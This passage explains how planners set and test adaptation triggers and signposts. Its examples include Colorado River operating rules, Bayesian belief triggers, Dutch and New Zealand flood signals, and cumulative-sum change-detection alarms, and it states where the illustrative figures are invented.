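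The planners tested four lists. In the Declining Supply futures, the broadest list and the one designed for reliability led to the fewest years with Lake Mead critically low, and they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A list with an environmental focus cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

All four lists used the same triggers. In a 2015 dissertation at RAND, Evan Bloom kept the broadest list and varied the triggers. Triggers that started projects sooner reduced the number of futures in which the basin missed its objectives, but widened the range of possible costs. He also compared the results by regret and found that no set of triggers was best in both the driest and the wettest conditions.

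Satisficing robustness can choose among such triggers, but only if the planner sets a minimum standard for cost too. These invented figures show the share of futures in which each trigger meets the standard:

| Start projects when Lake Mead falls to | Lake stays above 1,000 feet | Cost stays below the ceiling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,075 feet | 80% | 55% | 45% |
| 1,050 feet | 72% | 78% | 58% |
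| 1,025 feet | 60% | 90% | 52% |

A planner who counts only the lake level chooses 1,075 feet, and would choose a higher trigger if one were available. Starting a useful project earlier can only help the lake, so the earliest trigger meets the lake-level standard in at least as many futures as any other. This planner acts much like one who follows the worst-case rule. A planner who also applies the cost ceiling chooses 1,050 feet, although this choice depends on where the ceiling is set and on how many dry futures the analyst included.

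### How starting beliefs affect the trigger

Bloom also considered a trigger based on what planners believe. They begin with a probability for each vulnerability and revise it by Bayes' theorem as they observe the river. For two competing conditions, the calculation is

odds after = odds before × (probability of the observed flows under condition A ÷ their probability under condition B).

In his example, a planner in 2012 gives a 50 per cent probability to Declining Supply, 25 per cent to Severely Declining Supply and 25 per cent to everything else. The simulated flows stay near the historical average until 2020, then fall so far that the average since 2012 drops to about 12 million acre-feet a year, which is a severe decline. By 2040 the planner is sure that supply is declining, but not that the decline is severe. A planner who had started with a higher probability of severe decline would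 be closer to the truth by then.

The effect of the starting belief can be very large. Suppose that flows average 12 million acre-feet a year in a severe decline and 13.5 million in a milder one, and vary independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 4 million. If the decline is severe, the odds in favour of that explanation grow by about 7 per cent in a typical year. For planners who consider only these two possibilities and escalate at a belief of 80 per cent, the typical waiting times are:

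| Starting belief in a severe decline | Years until the belief reaches 80% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 43 |
| 1 in 3 | 30 |
| 2 in 3 | 10 |

The first and last planners use the same trigger and watch the same river, but act 33 years apart. Lowering the trigger to 70 per cent brings all three dates forward by about eight years and leaves the gap unchanged. Real flows also tend to come in runs of wet and dry years, so each new year adds less information than this calculation assumes.

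If the parties disagree about the starting probabilities, they can therefore also disagree about whether a belief trigger has been reached, which the trigger was meant to settle. Bloom found that if the probability of Severely Declining Supply is about 30 per cent, the projects in the Basin Study will probably not be enough, and the basin will need more fundamental measures such as water markets and new pricing. His example planner started at 25 per cent, so a planner who started slightly higher could already be at that threshold before observing a year of flow.

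Bloom used these thresholds mainly to show when officials should review the plan. In one pathway, the basin adds 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030. If observations and beliefs then point to a severe decline, it raises the total to more than 3.6 million in the following decade. He didn't expect this increase to happen automatically. A review gives planners with different starting beliefs a chance to debate them, but planners should count the time it takes as part of the lead time.

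### Testing rules for the period after 2026

In 2023 the Interior Department (2023) intended the next rules to last about 20 years, like the previous ones. The Bureau published a draft analysis in January 2026 and a final one in July, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. The final version compared six alternatives:

| Alternative | What determines the Lower Basin's cuts | Largest cut (million acre-feet a year) |
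|---|---|---|
| No Action | Annual decisions, with cuts by legal priority | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | Elevation of Lake Mead | 1.48 |
| Supply Driven | Elevation of Lake Mead | 2.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | Combined storage in both lakes | 3.0 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Storage in seven reservoirs and recent flows | 4.0 |
| Preferred Alternative, as modelled | Rules renewed about every two years | 3.6 |

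These maximums include assumptions about smaller deliveries to Mexico. The upper states and the lower states had each submitted a proposal, but the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) decided that neither was an adequate basis for operating the two lakes together.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft, explains the tests (DMDU stands for "decision making under deep uncertainty"). The Bureau combined 400 streamflow sequences with three starting storage levels and simulated each alternative in the resulting 1,200 futures from 2027 to 2060. It then measured satisficing robustness, the percentage of futures in which an alternative met a performance goal. Each goal specified a quantity, a threshold, whether the quantity should be above or below the threshold, and how often. One goal was for Lake Powell to stay above 3,500 feet in 100 per cent of months.

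With that goal, a single bad month out of 408 counts as a failure, just as 20 bad years would. Within each future, the measure is as strict as the worst-case rule, but it tolerates failure in some futures. This strictness may suit a dam that a short period of low water could damage. For goals such as recreation or fish habitat, it may make more sense to require good conditions less often, and the Bureau asked specialists to help set the standards. The draft contains more than 100 analyses covering 17 kinds of resource.

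The Bureau of Reclamation preferred this approach to an ordinary risk analysis because the percentage of simulations that fail depends heavily on which simulations the analyst includes. It used the robustness scores to rank the alternatives, not as probabilities of success. That restriction is sensible, but rankings can also depend on the mix of futures. Suppose alternative X meets a goal in 50 per cent of dry futures and 70 per cent of wet ones, while Y meets it in 30 and 95 per cent. With equal numbers of dry and wet futures, Y ranks higher, by 62.5 per cent to 60. If two-thirds of the futures are dry, X ranks higher, by about 57 per cent to 52. The Bureau reduced this problem by designing sequences that covered a broad range of conditions with few gaps, but covering the range evenly is also a choice of weights. Under minimax regret, an unused proposal can change the other alternatives'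 scores, but here it can't.

In *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Bonham (2023) developed algorithms and interactive tools for the negotiations. The Bureau also ran a website where anyone could design and test a strategy. By November 2025 the site had 791 registered users, who had created 356 strategies, and the site helped shape the rules in two of the alternatives. In a comment published by Audubon (2026), a coalition welcomed the Bureau's analysis because the Bureau no longer assumed that flows would soon recover.

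### A ten-year drought as a warning

The Bureau also used PRIM to find the conditions in which each alternative failed. It tested 15 streamflow statistics, such as the driest single year and the average over the driest ten years, and used only one at a time to keep the results easy to understand. For each statistic, it chose the value at which about 90 per cent of the futures on the safe side met the goal. It then selected the statistic that best predicted failure on the other side.

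The 90 per cent rule limits false reassurance but not false alarms, which depend on how many futures on the dangerous side fail. That priority is reasonable for protecting a dam, but a water user facing an unnecessary cut might prefer to limit false alarms instead.

The Bureau of Reclamation found that, under the Supply Driven alternative, Lake Powell was likely to drop below 3,500 feet if flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over any ten-year period. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. The Bureau therefore expects this alternative to fail unless the future is wetter than recent years. The comparison is useful because people can understand it without agreeing on a probability. However, the two figures differ by less than 1 per cent, so it would be wrong to treat 11.9 million as a sharp boundary.

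### The rules the government adopted

On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department adopted the Preferred Alternative, a framework for 2027 to 2036, because the states had not agreed on long-term rules. The framework limits later rules, for example by capping the Lower Basin states' cuts at 3 million acre-feet a year, but doesn't specify which conditions trigger which cuts. The Bureau therefore had to simulate one possible set of rules to test it. The Interior Department says those modelling assumptions don't bind it, so the robustness scores are for rules it may never use.

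The first two-year rules are in the Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). For Lake Powell they still work as triggers, based on the elevation that the Bureau projects each August for 1 October:

| Projected elevation of Lake Powell (feet) | Annual releases the Bureau tries, in order (million acre-feet) |
|---|---|
| 3,565 or higher | 8.23, 8.0, 7.5 |
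| 3,540 to 3,565 | 8.0, 7.5, 7.0 |
| Below 3,540 | 7.0, or a decision in April between 6.0 and 7.0 |

For the year that began in October 2026, the Bureau of Reclamation planned to start with low releases from Lake Powell and settle the annual total in April. The Bureau uses the first release that keeps the lake above 3,510 feet, and can reduce it to 6.0 million acre-feet later if the projections get worse.

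Lake Mead no longer has tiers, and the Lower Basin states lose 1.25 million acre-feet in each of 2027 and 2028. Arizona loses 760,000 of that, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. If the Bureau projects that the lake will fall below 1,010 feet within 12 months, the government must consult the states, the tribes and others about further action.

This is only part of an escalation trigger, because nobody has specified the stronger response. The Interior Department prefers to leave room for an agreement among the states, and a voluntary agreement would probably be easier to enforce than an imposed cut. But the states had negotiated for about three years without reaching one. If the next consultation took even half as long, it would outlast the 12 months of warning.

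The signpost is also less cautious than the analysis behind it, because the projection for Lake Mead uses the median inflow, and about half of the inflows the Bureau considers are lower. A trigger based on this projection is close to a nominal policy with a safety margin. The Bureau corrects some errors by updating its projections every month. For Lake Powell, any of its 24-month projections can start a consultation, not only the median one.

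The Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) lists the framework and the two-year rules as the current decision documents. Nevada and two of its water agencies sued on 24 August 2026 to have both documents cancelled, according to the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026). They allege, among other things, that the government failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives.

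### Conditions that planners can recognise only afterwards

Scenario discovery looks for the boundary between success and failure in complete simulations, where the average flow from 2027 to 2060 and the ten driest years are already known. An official in 2032 has only five years of that record, so a condition with high coverage and density can be a poor warning.

The Bureau's ten-year condition might be confirmed only after the failure it describes. If a drought begins now, planners need ten years of data to calculate its ten-year average. If the basin used 1.5 million acre-feet a year more than flowed in, the 12.5 million in the two lakes would last a little over eight years, and the lakes would fall to the failure thresholds well before that.

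Planners can get an earlier signal by calculating how much flow the remaining years would need to avoid the condition. Ten years at 11.9 million acre-feet total 119 million, so if the first six years average 11 million, the last four must average at least 13.25 million. Officials can compare that requirement with recent flows each year. The long-run average is harder to use this way because it could still recover in the decades after a few dry years. Also, with the variability assumed earlier, a five-year average has a standard error of about 1.8 million acre-feet, which is larger than the difference between the mild and severe declines.

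This problem doesn't invalidate the robustness scores, because the simulated manager in the Basin Study saw only past flows and current lake levels, and the rules the Bureau tested also respond to information available at the time. Hindsight enters when planners use a condition from scenario discovery as a signpost. Before doing that, they should recalculate its coverage and density using only the data that would exist on the date of the decision. A condition such as "the average since 2027 is below 13 million acre-feet" might then look much less reliable in 2032 than in 2060.

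This matters more for responses that take longer to carry out. The government can decide in August to reduce deliveries from the following January, so the current lake level may be a good enough signpost for cuts. A desalination plant or a large recycling scheme takes years to build. Planners who wait for the streamflow record to show what kind of future they are in will probably start these projects too late. If they start earlier, they have to rely partly on the beliefs they held before the record began.

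## Sea-level and flood signals: whether a trigger can fire in time

Like planners on the Colorado River, coastal planners may have to start large projects before the record shows which future is unfolding. Raising a sea dike or moving a community inland can take decades, and storms make each year's highest water level vary so much that a trend is slow to appear. Researchers in the Netherlands and New Zealand have calculated when flood triggers would fire and how often they would fire too early or too late. In several of their examples, no trigger value keeps both errors rare.

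### Working backwards from the failure threshold

Planners set a trigger backwards from the failure threshold, as in the earlier dike example, by subtracting the rise during the lead time and a margin for errors in the gauge. Here the gauge can be perfect and the agency still needs a margin, because one stormy year says little about the long-run average. The agency can average many years to reduce this noise, but the average then lags behind the present:

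trigger = failure threshold − rise during the lead time − lag of the average − margin for noise

The Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam between the Wadden Sea and Lake IJssel, has a safety standard that allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure per year. Researchers at Delft University of Technology studied a plan to raise the dam once that chance reached 1 in 5,000. In their model, each year's highest storm surge follows a Gumbel distribution, a common choice for yearly extremes, with a scale of 39.4 centimetres. For very high surges, the chance of exceeding a given height doubles when the whole distribution shifts up by 39.4 × ln 2, or about 27 centimetres. If storms become stronger, the chance of failure therefore rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 once the average yearly maximum has risen by about 27 centimetres.

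Suppose that stronger storms raise the yearly maximum by 5 millimetres a year, that raising the dam takes 20 years, and that the agency watches a 20-year average. (These three figures are invented.)

| Step | Centimetres, compared with today's average |
|---|---|
| Failure threshold | 27 |
| Rise during the lead time | −10 |
| Lag, because the average describes the level about ten years earlier | −5 |
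| Margin that gives the reading a 90% chance of reaching the trigger on time | −14 |
| Trigger | −2 |

The trigger is below today's average, so even if storms never became stronger, the agency would have a 57 per cent chance of triggering the work at its first reading.

An agency that treated its reading as the true water level would subtract only the 10 centimetres and set the trigger at 17. In the last year it could start building on time, there would be about a two-in-three chance that its reading was still below the trigger. A run of bad storms might have set off the trigger earlier, so the chance of being late is somewhat lower. Protecting against a faster rise, as the Rotterdam planners did, doesn't correct this error, because the error comes from the reading.

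A longer record hardly helps. Averaging over 40 years reduces the margin for noise to 10 centimetres, but it also increases the lag to 10 centimetres, which puts the trigger at −3 centimetres. Four more gauges would help if each recorded different storms. The margin would fall to about 6 centimetres, the trigger would rise to 6 centimetres, and the chance of a false alarm at the first reading would be 11 per cent. Shortening the lead time to five years would raise the trigger by about as much as adding the gauges.

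The noise is ordinary risk, because the example assumes the agency knows how much yearly maxima vary, but the rate of rise is deeply uncertain. If the rate could be 1 centimetre a year, a cautious agency would have to subtract another 15 centimetres for the lead time and the lag, and would start work at almost any reading.

### Five tests for a Dutch signpost

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate*, describe how the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan for flood protection and fresh water, chose its signposts. The programme had set up a Signal Group of ten experts to watch for developments that might require a change of plan. Haasnoot and her colleagues judge a signpost by five tests:

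- *Measurability*: people can observe the signpost and tell when it reaches its critical value.
- *Timeliness*: it shows a change early enough to prepare and carry out the response.
- *Reliability*: false alarms and missed alarms are both unlikely.
- *Convincibility*: the people who would have to act find it believable, for example because they trust its source or because it agrees with other information.
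- *Institutional connectivity*: it fits the way the responsible authorities make decisions.

The tests often conflict. Flood damage is convincing because the policy is meant to prevent it, but large floods are rare, and damage also depends on where people build. Global mean sea level is closer to the cause and less noisy, so it can show a change earlier, but it is less directly tied to the decisions of any particular Dutch authority. The Delta Programme therefore paired some of its main signposts with others that may react sooner. For example, it counts how often the storm surge barriers close, including the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, and also counts the alarms that warn of a possible closure, which are more frequent and should show a change first.

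To test whether a trigger could fire in time, analysts generated many artificial records for today's climate and for a scenario with 4°C of warming by 2100. For each year, they calculated whether a statistical test could distinguish the two at the 5 per cent significance level.

| Signpost | When the signal appears in the warming scenario | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | Between 2018 and 2035, on average | Flood protection |
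| Highest precipitation deficit of the year | About 2025 to 2035, in half of the records | More capacity to bring in fresh water |
| Average river flow in the summer half-year | About 2035 to 2045 | More water storage |
| Extreme river flow | Hard to detect reliably in time | Flood protection along rivers |

The precipitation deficit is the amount by which evaporation exceeds rainfall. One response is to increase the capacity of a supply channel near Gouda from 15 to 24 cubic metres a second, a modest project compared with rebuilding river defences.

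Haasnoot and colleagues suggest using average summer flow as a substitute for extreme flow, because the scenario combines drier summers with higher winter peaks. This gives an earlier signal only if summer and winter flows change together as the scenario assumes. If winter floods grew while summer flows stayed the same, summer flow would give no warning. A signal in 2040 would also be late for large works. Haasnoot and colleagues mention 20 to 30 years as a possible lead time for flood defences, so a project begun then would be ready between 2060 and 2070.

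In 2018 the programme hadn't yet quantified most signposts. It counted an observed trend, or a change in how often something happened, as a signal. Most of these signals were not yet triggers, because a trend shows that conditions are changing but not how close they are to the failure threshold.

Some people involved in the programme questioned whether it needed the system, since it already used scenarios and revised its plans every six years. But scenarios can't show which future is happening, and each revision still needs evidence. The objection is stronger when a signal arrives after the decision is due. When the Signal Group warned that sea-level rise might accelerate, the programme responded with more research but did not change its construction schedule.

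### Counting small floods in New Zealand

Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, in *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate*, advise New Zealand councils not to rely on mean sea level alone. Mean sea level varies from year to year, partly because of climate cycles such as El Niño, so it doesn't reliably give a timely trigger. They suggest counting moderate coastal floods over a fixed period. As the sea rises, water levels that only storms used to reach become common, and small floods become more frequent before large ones do.

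Members of the team worked out such a system for six tide gauges around New Zealand. They combined the recorded spread of tides and storm surges with projections of sea level under three emissions scenarios. At each stage, the count that matters is five floods in ten years, but the height of the floods differs:

| Stage | Yearly chance of such a flood at today's sea level | Expected in ten years today | Median start of the ten years with five floods |
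|---|---|---|---|
| Early signal | 18% | 1.8 | 2030 |
| Trigger | 5% | 0.5 | 2043 |
| Failure threshold | 1% | 0.1 | 2054 |

Chance alone would rarely set off this system. If sea level stayed the same and each year counted at most once, the smallest of these floods would occur in five years out of ten in only about 2 per cent of decades. The trigger would be met in less than 0.01 per cent of decades.

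A late trigger is a bigger problem. The researchers report 80 per cent confidence that the early signal will come before the failure threshold, but only 50 per cent that the trigger will. The dates also mark the start of a ten-year period, and the fifth flood, which sets off the trigger, may come years later. In the median case, the trigger's ten years run from 2043 to 2052, and the failure period begins in 2054. A council that saw the fifth flood in 2052 would have two years left, although the harm would build up over the following decade.

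That is enough for some responses. Lawrence and colleagues think a small beach nourishment scheme, which adds sand to a beach, may need only a few years. Managed retreat, which moves people and buildings away from the coast, could take a decade or several. Their definition of lead time includes consulting residents and Māori communities, designing, costing and funding the project, changing land-use plans, holding hearings, buying land and building. Even the early signal's ten years end only about 15 years before the period of failure begins, so both the signal and the trigger come too late for a retreat that takes three decades.

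The council could count smaller floods or require fewer of them, but it might then act decades too soon. The researchers found it hard to design a signal that would almost certainly precede the failure threshold, but not by several decades. They project with only medium confidence that the ten-year period containing the trigger will begin between 2033 and 2063, depending on the place and the scenario.

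The same counts don't work on every coast. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, tides cause most of the variation in water level, so a rare flood is barely higher than a common one. A small rise in sea level moves these coasts quickly through all three stages, and some of the early signals are already happening. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, rare storm surges are far higher than ordinary high water, and these coasts are unlikely to reach the New Zealand failure threshold before 2200.

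The team therefore redesigned the system for these places. For Galveston and Cuxhaven, it set each threshold at three floods in ten years, counting floods with a yearly chance of 18 per cent for the early signal, 10 per cent for the trigger and 5 per cent for failure. Noise matters much more with these settings. With no rise in sea level, and counting at most one flood a year, chance alone would produce the early signal in about 26 per cent of decades and the trigger in about 7 per cent.

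For the coasts with large tides, the researchers raised the failure threshold so that the three stages would be clearly separated in time. At Zanzibar it became 50 floods in ten years, each reaching a height that now has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. A real council shouldn't choose its threshold this way, though it may be reasonable for an illustration. Lawrence and colleagues define the threshold as something people do not want to happen, so it should depend on how much flooding residents will tolerate rather than on how easily the stages can be told apart.

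Reliable signals are even harder to get from rivers. Lawrence and colleagues point out that one large flood, even the largest on record, doesn't show that climate change has affected the river. The river signal they tested was right more often than wrong, but they call it "not a highly reliable basis" for decisions and investment.

Under both the Dutch and New Zealand approaches, planners should avoid using rare floods as signposts. The Dutch use averages instead, and the New Zealanders use small, frequent floods. On a coast where the sea is rising steadily, an advantage of counting small floods is that residents can see them.

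### Two signposts on the Niger

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, tested signposts using real river flows. They supposed that Niamey, the capital of Niger, had adopted an adaptive flood policy in 1985, then checked when the flows recorded after that would have triggered action. The city's levees could hold back 2,000 cubic metres a second, and the city would accept one flood in 25 years on average. If floods became more frequent than that, it would raise the levees to hold back 2,700.

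The study judges each signpost by its *relevance*, or how closely the quantity behind it follows the uncertainty that matters, and its *observability*, or how accurately the available data reveal that quantity. A signpost's value is the product of the two, so one that does very badly on either is of little use. The monitoring system should also be *complete*, tracking every uncertainty that could make the policy fail, and *parsimonious*, with no more signposts than it needs.

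One of the two signposts tested was the highest flow in the past 25 years. It is highly relevant because a flow above 2,000 is exactly what the city wants to avoid, but a single extreme value is very noisy. If the trigger is 2,000, the chance that the signpost has passed it depends on the true flood risk as follows, assuming independent years:

| True chance of a flood each year | Chance that the 25-year maximum has passed 2,000 |
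|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 22% |
| 1 in 50 | 40% |
| 1 in 25 (failure threshold) | 64% |
| 2 in 25 | 88% |

The trigger would have a 40 per cent chance of a false alarm in a city with half the acceptable risk, and a 12 per cent chance of failing to fire in a city with twice the acceptable risk. It also gives no warning of the first flood, because a flow above 2,000 has already passed the levees.

The other signpost was the 15-year average of yearly maximum flows. It is less noisy but hardly reflects changes in how much the maxima vary. In the study's model, the yearly maxima have a location μ and a scale σ, which measures their spread. The city is at its failure threshold when μ = 2,000 − 3.2σ, which corresponds to an average yearly maximum of about 2,000 − 2.6σ. This critical average is about 1,480 cubic metres a second if σ is 200 and about 1,210 if σ is 300. A planner who isn't sure of the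 spread therefore has a range of possible triggers, and a worst-case planner would use the lowest.

In 1985 the average indicated fairly clearly that the levees were adequate, while the 25-year maximum was too noisy to be reassuring. The average began to rise in 1997. The maximum stayed below its trigger range until 2010, and both signposts passed the top of their ranges in 2012. Raso and colleagues regard the average as an early warning and the maximum as confirmation, but acknowledge that even together they don't give a clear signal.

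The agreement in 2012 is weaker evidence than it looks because both signposts use the same yearly floods, so one very high flow raises both. Raso and colleagues warn that overlapping signposts can give a false sense of confirmation. They also set the triggers at the failure threshold and subtracted nothing for lead time. If the levees had taken five years to raise, a city that waited for both signposts to pass the top of their ranges would have had too little protection until 2017.

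### Choosing how early to be

The Afsluitdijk study maps each possible trigger value to its chances of error. If the trigger fires when the dam needs reinforcing, the adaptation is timely. If it fires when nothing has changed, the study calls the result regretful adaptation. If it fails to fire when the dam needs reinforcing, the work is late or never happens. Raising the trigger value makes false alarms less common but missed alarms more common.

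Haasnoot and colleagues grade Dutch signals by statistical significance, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. They propose up to 5 per cent for a strong signal, 5 to 15 per cent for a moderate one and below 25 per cent for a weak one. Applied to the average of the dam's yearly maxima over 20 years, their upper limits give these triggers:

| Signal | Trigger (cm above today's average) | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a missed alarm at the failure threshold |
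|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 19 | 5% | 22% |
| Moderate | 12 | 15% | 8% |
| Weak | 8 | 25% | 4% |

An agency that waits for a signal at the conventional 5 per cent significance level has a 22 per cent chance of seeing none even when the dam has reached its failure threshold. The 22 per cent leaves out lead time and lag, so the chance of acting too late is higher. Scientists use a low significance level because they expect the person who claims a change to prove it. The Afsluitdijk researchers object that in flood protection a missed alarm can do as much harm as a false one, so planners should consider both.

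The 5 per cent level means that an unchanged climate would produce a result this strong only 5 per cent of the time. Haasnoot and colleagues also misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the climate is changing. That probability also depends on how likely the planners thought a change was before they saw the data, as with the belief triggers on the Colorado.

The Afsluitdijk plan includes a second trigger. If the chance of failure fell to 1 in 12,000, the government could remove part of the dam's outer core and use the space for nature and recreation. With stronger or weaker storms as the only change, this corresponds to a fall of just 7 centimetres in the average yearly maximum. The table shows the chance of each kind of error if the trigger is halfway between today's average and the failure threshold or, for the nature plan, the 1 in 12,000 level:

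| Change to detect | Gauges | Chance of a false alarm, and of a missed one |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 27 cm | 1 | 11% |
| Fall of 7 cm | 1 | 38% |
| Fall of 7 cm | 5, with independent readings | 24% |
| Fall of 7 cm | 5, with a correlation of 0.5 between readings | 34% |

These approximate figures help explain why the researchers found that one gauge was good enough for the decision to raise the dam, but that no trigger for the nature plan kept both errors low. Adding four neighbouring gauges improved the result, though a considerable risk of error remained. The researchers assumed the five gauges were independent and acknowledged that correlation would weaken the result. Gauges along the same coast record many of the same storms, so the improvement could be small.

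The choice of signpost mattered too. The ten-year average rate of sea-level rise detected faster sea-level rise very well but almost never detected stronger storms. The yearly maximum detected both. An agency that believed only the sea level could change would prefer the ten-year rate, and would have little warning if storms also grew stronger.

The researchers estimated that an unnecessary reinforcement would cost €380 million and a missed one €320 million. The second figure is the extra flood risk when the chance of failure doubles. They multiplied each cost by the chance of the corresponding error and added the results. The total was lowest for triggers between 2.3 and 2.6 metres, depending on whether the sea or the storms had changed. Adding the two costs with equal weight implicitly assumes that the dam is equally likely to be safe or at its failure threshold, and nobody has defended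 that assumption.

The total also omits the cost of a timely reinforcement, which is €380 million as well. If reinforcement removes only €320 million of extra risk, a planner who considers only these costs would never raise the dam. The case for raising it must rest on the safety standard or on losses that the estimate leaves out.

If the regret from a missed reinforcement is instead ten times that from an unnecessary one, minimax regret sets the trigger at about 6 centimetres above today's average, with a 30 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 3 per cent chance of missing a needed reinforcement. As in the alarm example, an agency that follows the worst-case rule acts at once whatever the record shows. Minimax regret does better only if the agency knows how noisy the record is. The Afsluitdijk model let the typical surge change but kept the spread of surges fixed, although a changing climate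 could alter the spread too.

### Acting before the signal is clear

An agency can use a low trigger for a cheap response and a higher one for an expensive response. Haasnoot and colleagues think weak signals may be enough to justify research or preparation, while large defences need stronger evidence. A false alarm from a weak signal then wastes only a design study. Preparation also shortens the remaining lead time, as in Sydney's readiness strategy for desalination, so construction can wait for a higher trigger.

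Some of the lead time is administrative, and a council can deal with part of that in advance. In Lawrence and colleagues' process, a council reviews its objectives, has the review audited and reports to residents before it starts work. New Zealand holds local elections every three years, and new councillors may want to reconsider a plan they didn't write. Lawrence and colleagues suggest writing triggers into plans with legal force. At Māpua, for example, Tasman District has used deferred zoning, which ties a change in permitted land use to a trigger.

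Councils can also combine several signposts, including social ones such as rising insurance premiums or the withdrawal of mortgages. The rule for combining them matters as much as the choice of signposts. Suppose two independent signposts each have the moderate signal's 15 per cent chance of a false alarm and 8 per cent chance of a missed one. Letting either start the response cuts the chance of a missed alarm to under 1 per cent but raises the chance of a false alarm to 28 per cent. Requiring both raises the chance of a missed alarm to 16 per cent and cuts the chance of a false alarm to 2 per cent. An agency with a long lead time should therefore generally let either signpost start preparation, even if it requires both before construction.

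For some projects, none of this provides enough time. Haasnoot and colleagues accept that waiting for a signal can be too risky when the lead time is long and being late would do great harm. The Afsluitdijk researchers similarly recommend considering a fixed robust design if no trigger keeps both errors low. The agency then has to choose the dike height now, without using the signpost, although it can keep monitoring for decisions that take less time to carry out.

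## Alarms on repeated readings: worst-case detection and changing one's mind

A *cumulative-sum alarm*, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence for a change as readings arrive, starts again from zero when the evidence points the other way, and sounds when the total reaches a limit. Unlike the long-run averages that flood agencies watch, it has no fixed averaging period. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in the 1950s for quality control in factories. Engineers also use change detection to look for intruders in computer networks and faults in infrastructure.

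The worst-case rule is fairly good at choosing an alarm limit that an agency sets before the first reading and then keeps. If officials instead reapply the rule after each reading, they may abandon the plan they first chose with it, and may even pay to avoid seeing a reading.

### Adding up the evidence

The running total S after reading number n is

S(n) = max(S(n − 1), 0) + L(x),

where x is the latest reading and L(x) is the logarithm of its probability if the change has happened, divided by its probability if it hasn't. Readings that are more likely after the change raise the total, and the others lower it. A negative total goes back to zero before the next reading, so that a long quiet period doesn't count against a change that comes later. The alarm sounds when S reaches the limit h.

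Suppose the readings vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the change raises the average by d. Then L(x) = d·x − d²/2, so an alarm designed for d = 1 adds x − 0.5 for each reading. With h = 4 and readings of 0.2, 1.4, −0.3, 2.1, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.5, the successive totals are −0.3, 0.9, 0.1, 1.7, 2.8, 3.2 and 4.2, and the alarm sounds at the seventh reading.

The limit, h, controls how often false alarms occur. If nothing has changed, the chance that a run starting from zero reaches h before it drops back to zero is at most 1 in e^h. For h = 4, that bound is about 1 in 55. Each run takes at least one reading, so false alarms are at least about 55 readings apart on average.

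Gary Lorden's criterion for judging such alarms uses the longest expected delay:

longest delay = max over t and past readings of E[readings from t until the alarm, given the past readings],

where t is the time of the change. The planner looks for the alarm with the shortest such delay among those whose false alarms are, on average, at least a chosen number of readings apart. For a CUSUM, the worst past is one that has left the total at zero or below. If the planner knows how the readings behave before and after the change, no other alarm does better on this criterion, as Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, report from earlier work.

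Lorden's criterion doesn't require a probability for when the change will happen, or whether it will. Unlike the worst-case planner with a single alarm, a planner who uses this criterion takes the readings into account, because the limit on false alarms rules out escalating immediately. Somebody still has to choose that limit, and so decide how much delay to accept to avoid a false alarm.

### When the change is smaller than expected

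If the true shift is θ, an alarm designed for d gains d·θ − d²/2 per reading on average. Dividing h by this gain gives an approximate delay. With h = 4, the results are:

| True shift | Delay if designed for a shift of 1 | Delay if designed for a shift of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 readings | 10 readings |
| 0.6 | 40 readings | 22 readings |
| 0.4 | No upward drift | 67 readings |

In an alarm designed to detect a shift of 1, any reading below 0.5 counts as evidence against a change and lowers the running total. A shift of 0.4 leaves the average reading below 0.5, so the total tends to fall, and the alarm sounds only after a chance run of high readings.

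The approximation is good when the gain is large, but it overstates the delay when the gain is small because it leaves out lucky runs and the reset, which stops the total from falling far. A closer calculation for a shift of 0.6 gives delays of about 19 and 21 readings, so the two alarms are almost equally fast. The alarm designed for 1 gives more false alarms, about one in 340 readings, compared with one in 580 for the other. (The figure of 55 was only a guaranteed minimum.) The choice of d matters more when false alarms must be very rare. If both alarms are limited to one false alarm in a million readings, the one designed for 1 takes about 500 readings to detect a shift of 0.4, and the one designed for 0.6 takes about 150.

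### Designing for the least favourable change

Usually nobody knows how large the change will be. Unnikrishnan and colleagues assume only that the behaviour of the readings lies within one uncertainty set before the change and within another after it. The planner minimises the longest delay over both sets while keeping false alarms within the limit for every possibility in the first set. They prove that the best alarm is an ordinary CUSUM designed for one possibility from each set, together called the *least favourable* pair. If the shift lies between 0.6 and 1, for example, the planner designs the alarm for a shift of 0.6.

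The proof needs three conditions:

- Of all the possibilities before the change, the least favourable one tends to give the highest values of L. Of all those after the change, it tends to give the lowest.
- A reading that is impossible under the least favourable behaviour before the change is also impossible under every other behaviour in that set.
- L varies continuously with the reading.

Under the first condition, any other pair would lead to fewer false alarms and shorter delays than the least favourable pair. The CUSUM therefore performs worst against the pair it was designed for, and no other alarm can do better against that pair. The theorem also assumes that the change is abrupt, unlike a slow rise in sea level, and that the readings are otherwise independent, which rules out a river with runs of wet and dry years.

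The method can also protect against faulty readings. In another example, up to 5 per cent of the readings can come from any source. The least favourable pair then caps L, so no single wild reading can move the total very far. If none of the readings is faulty, this alarm takes 15.1 readings to detect a shift of 1, compared with about 10.5 for an alarm without the protection. Allowing for only 0.5 per cent of faulty readings reduces the delay to 11.3.

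### Shifts too small to matter

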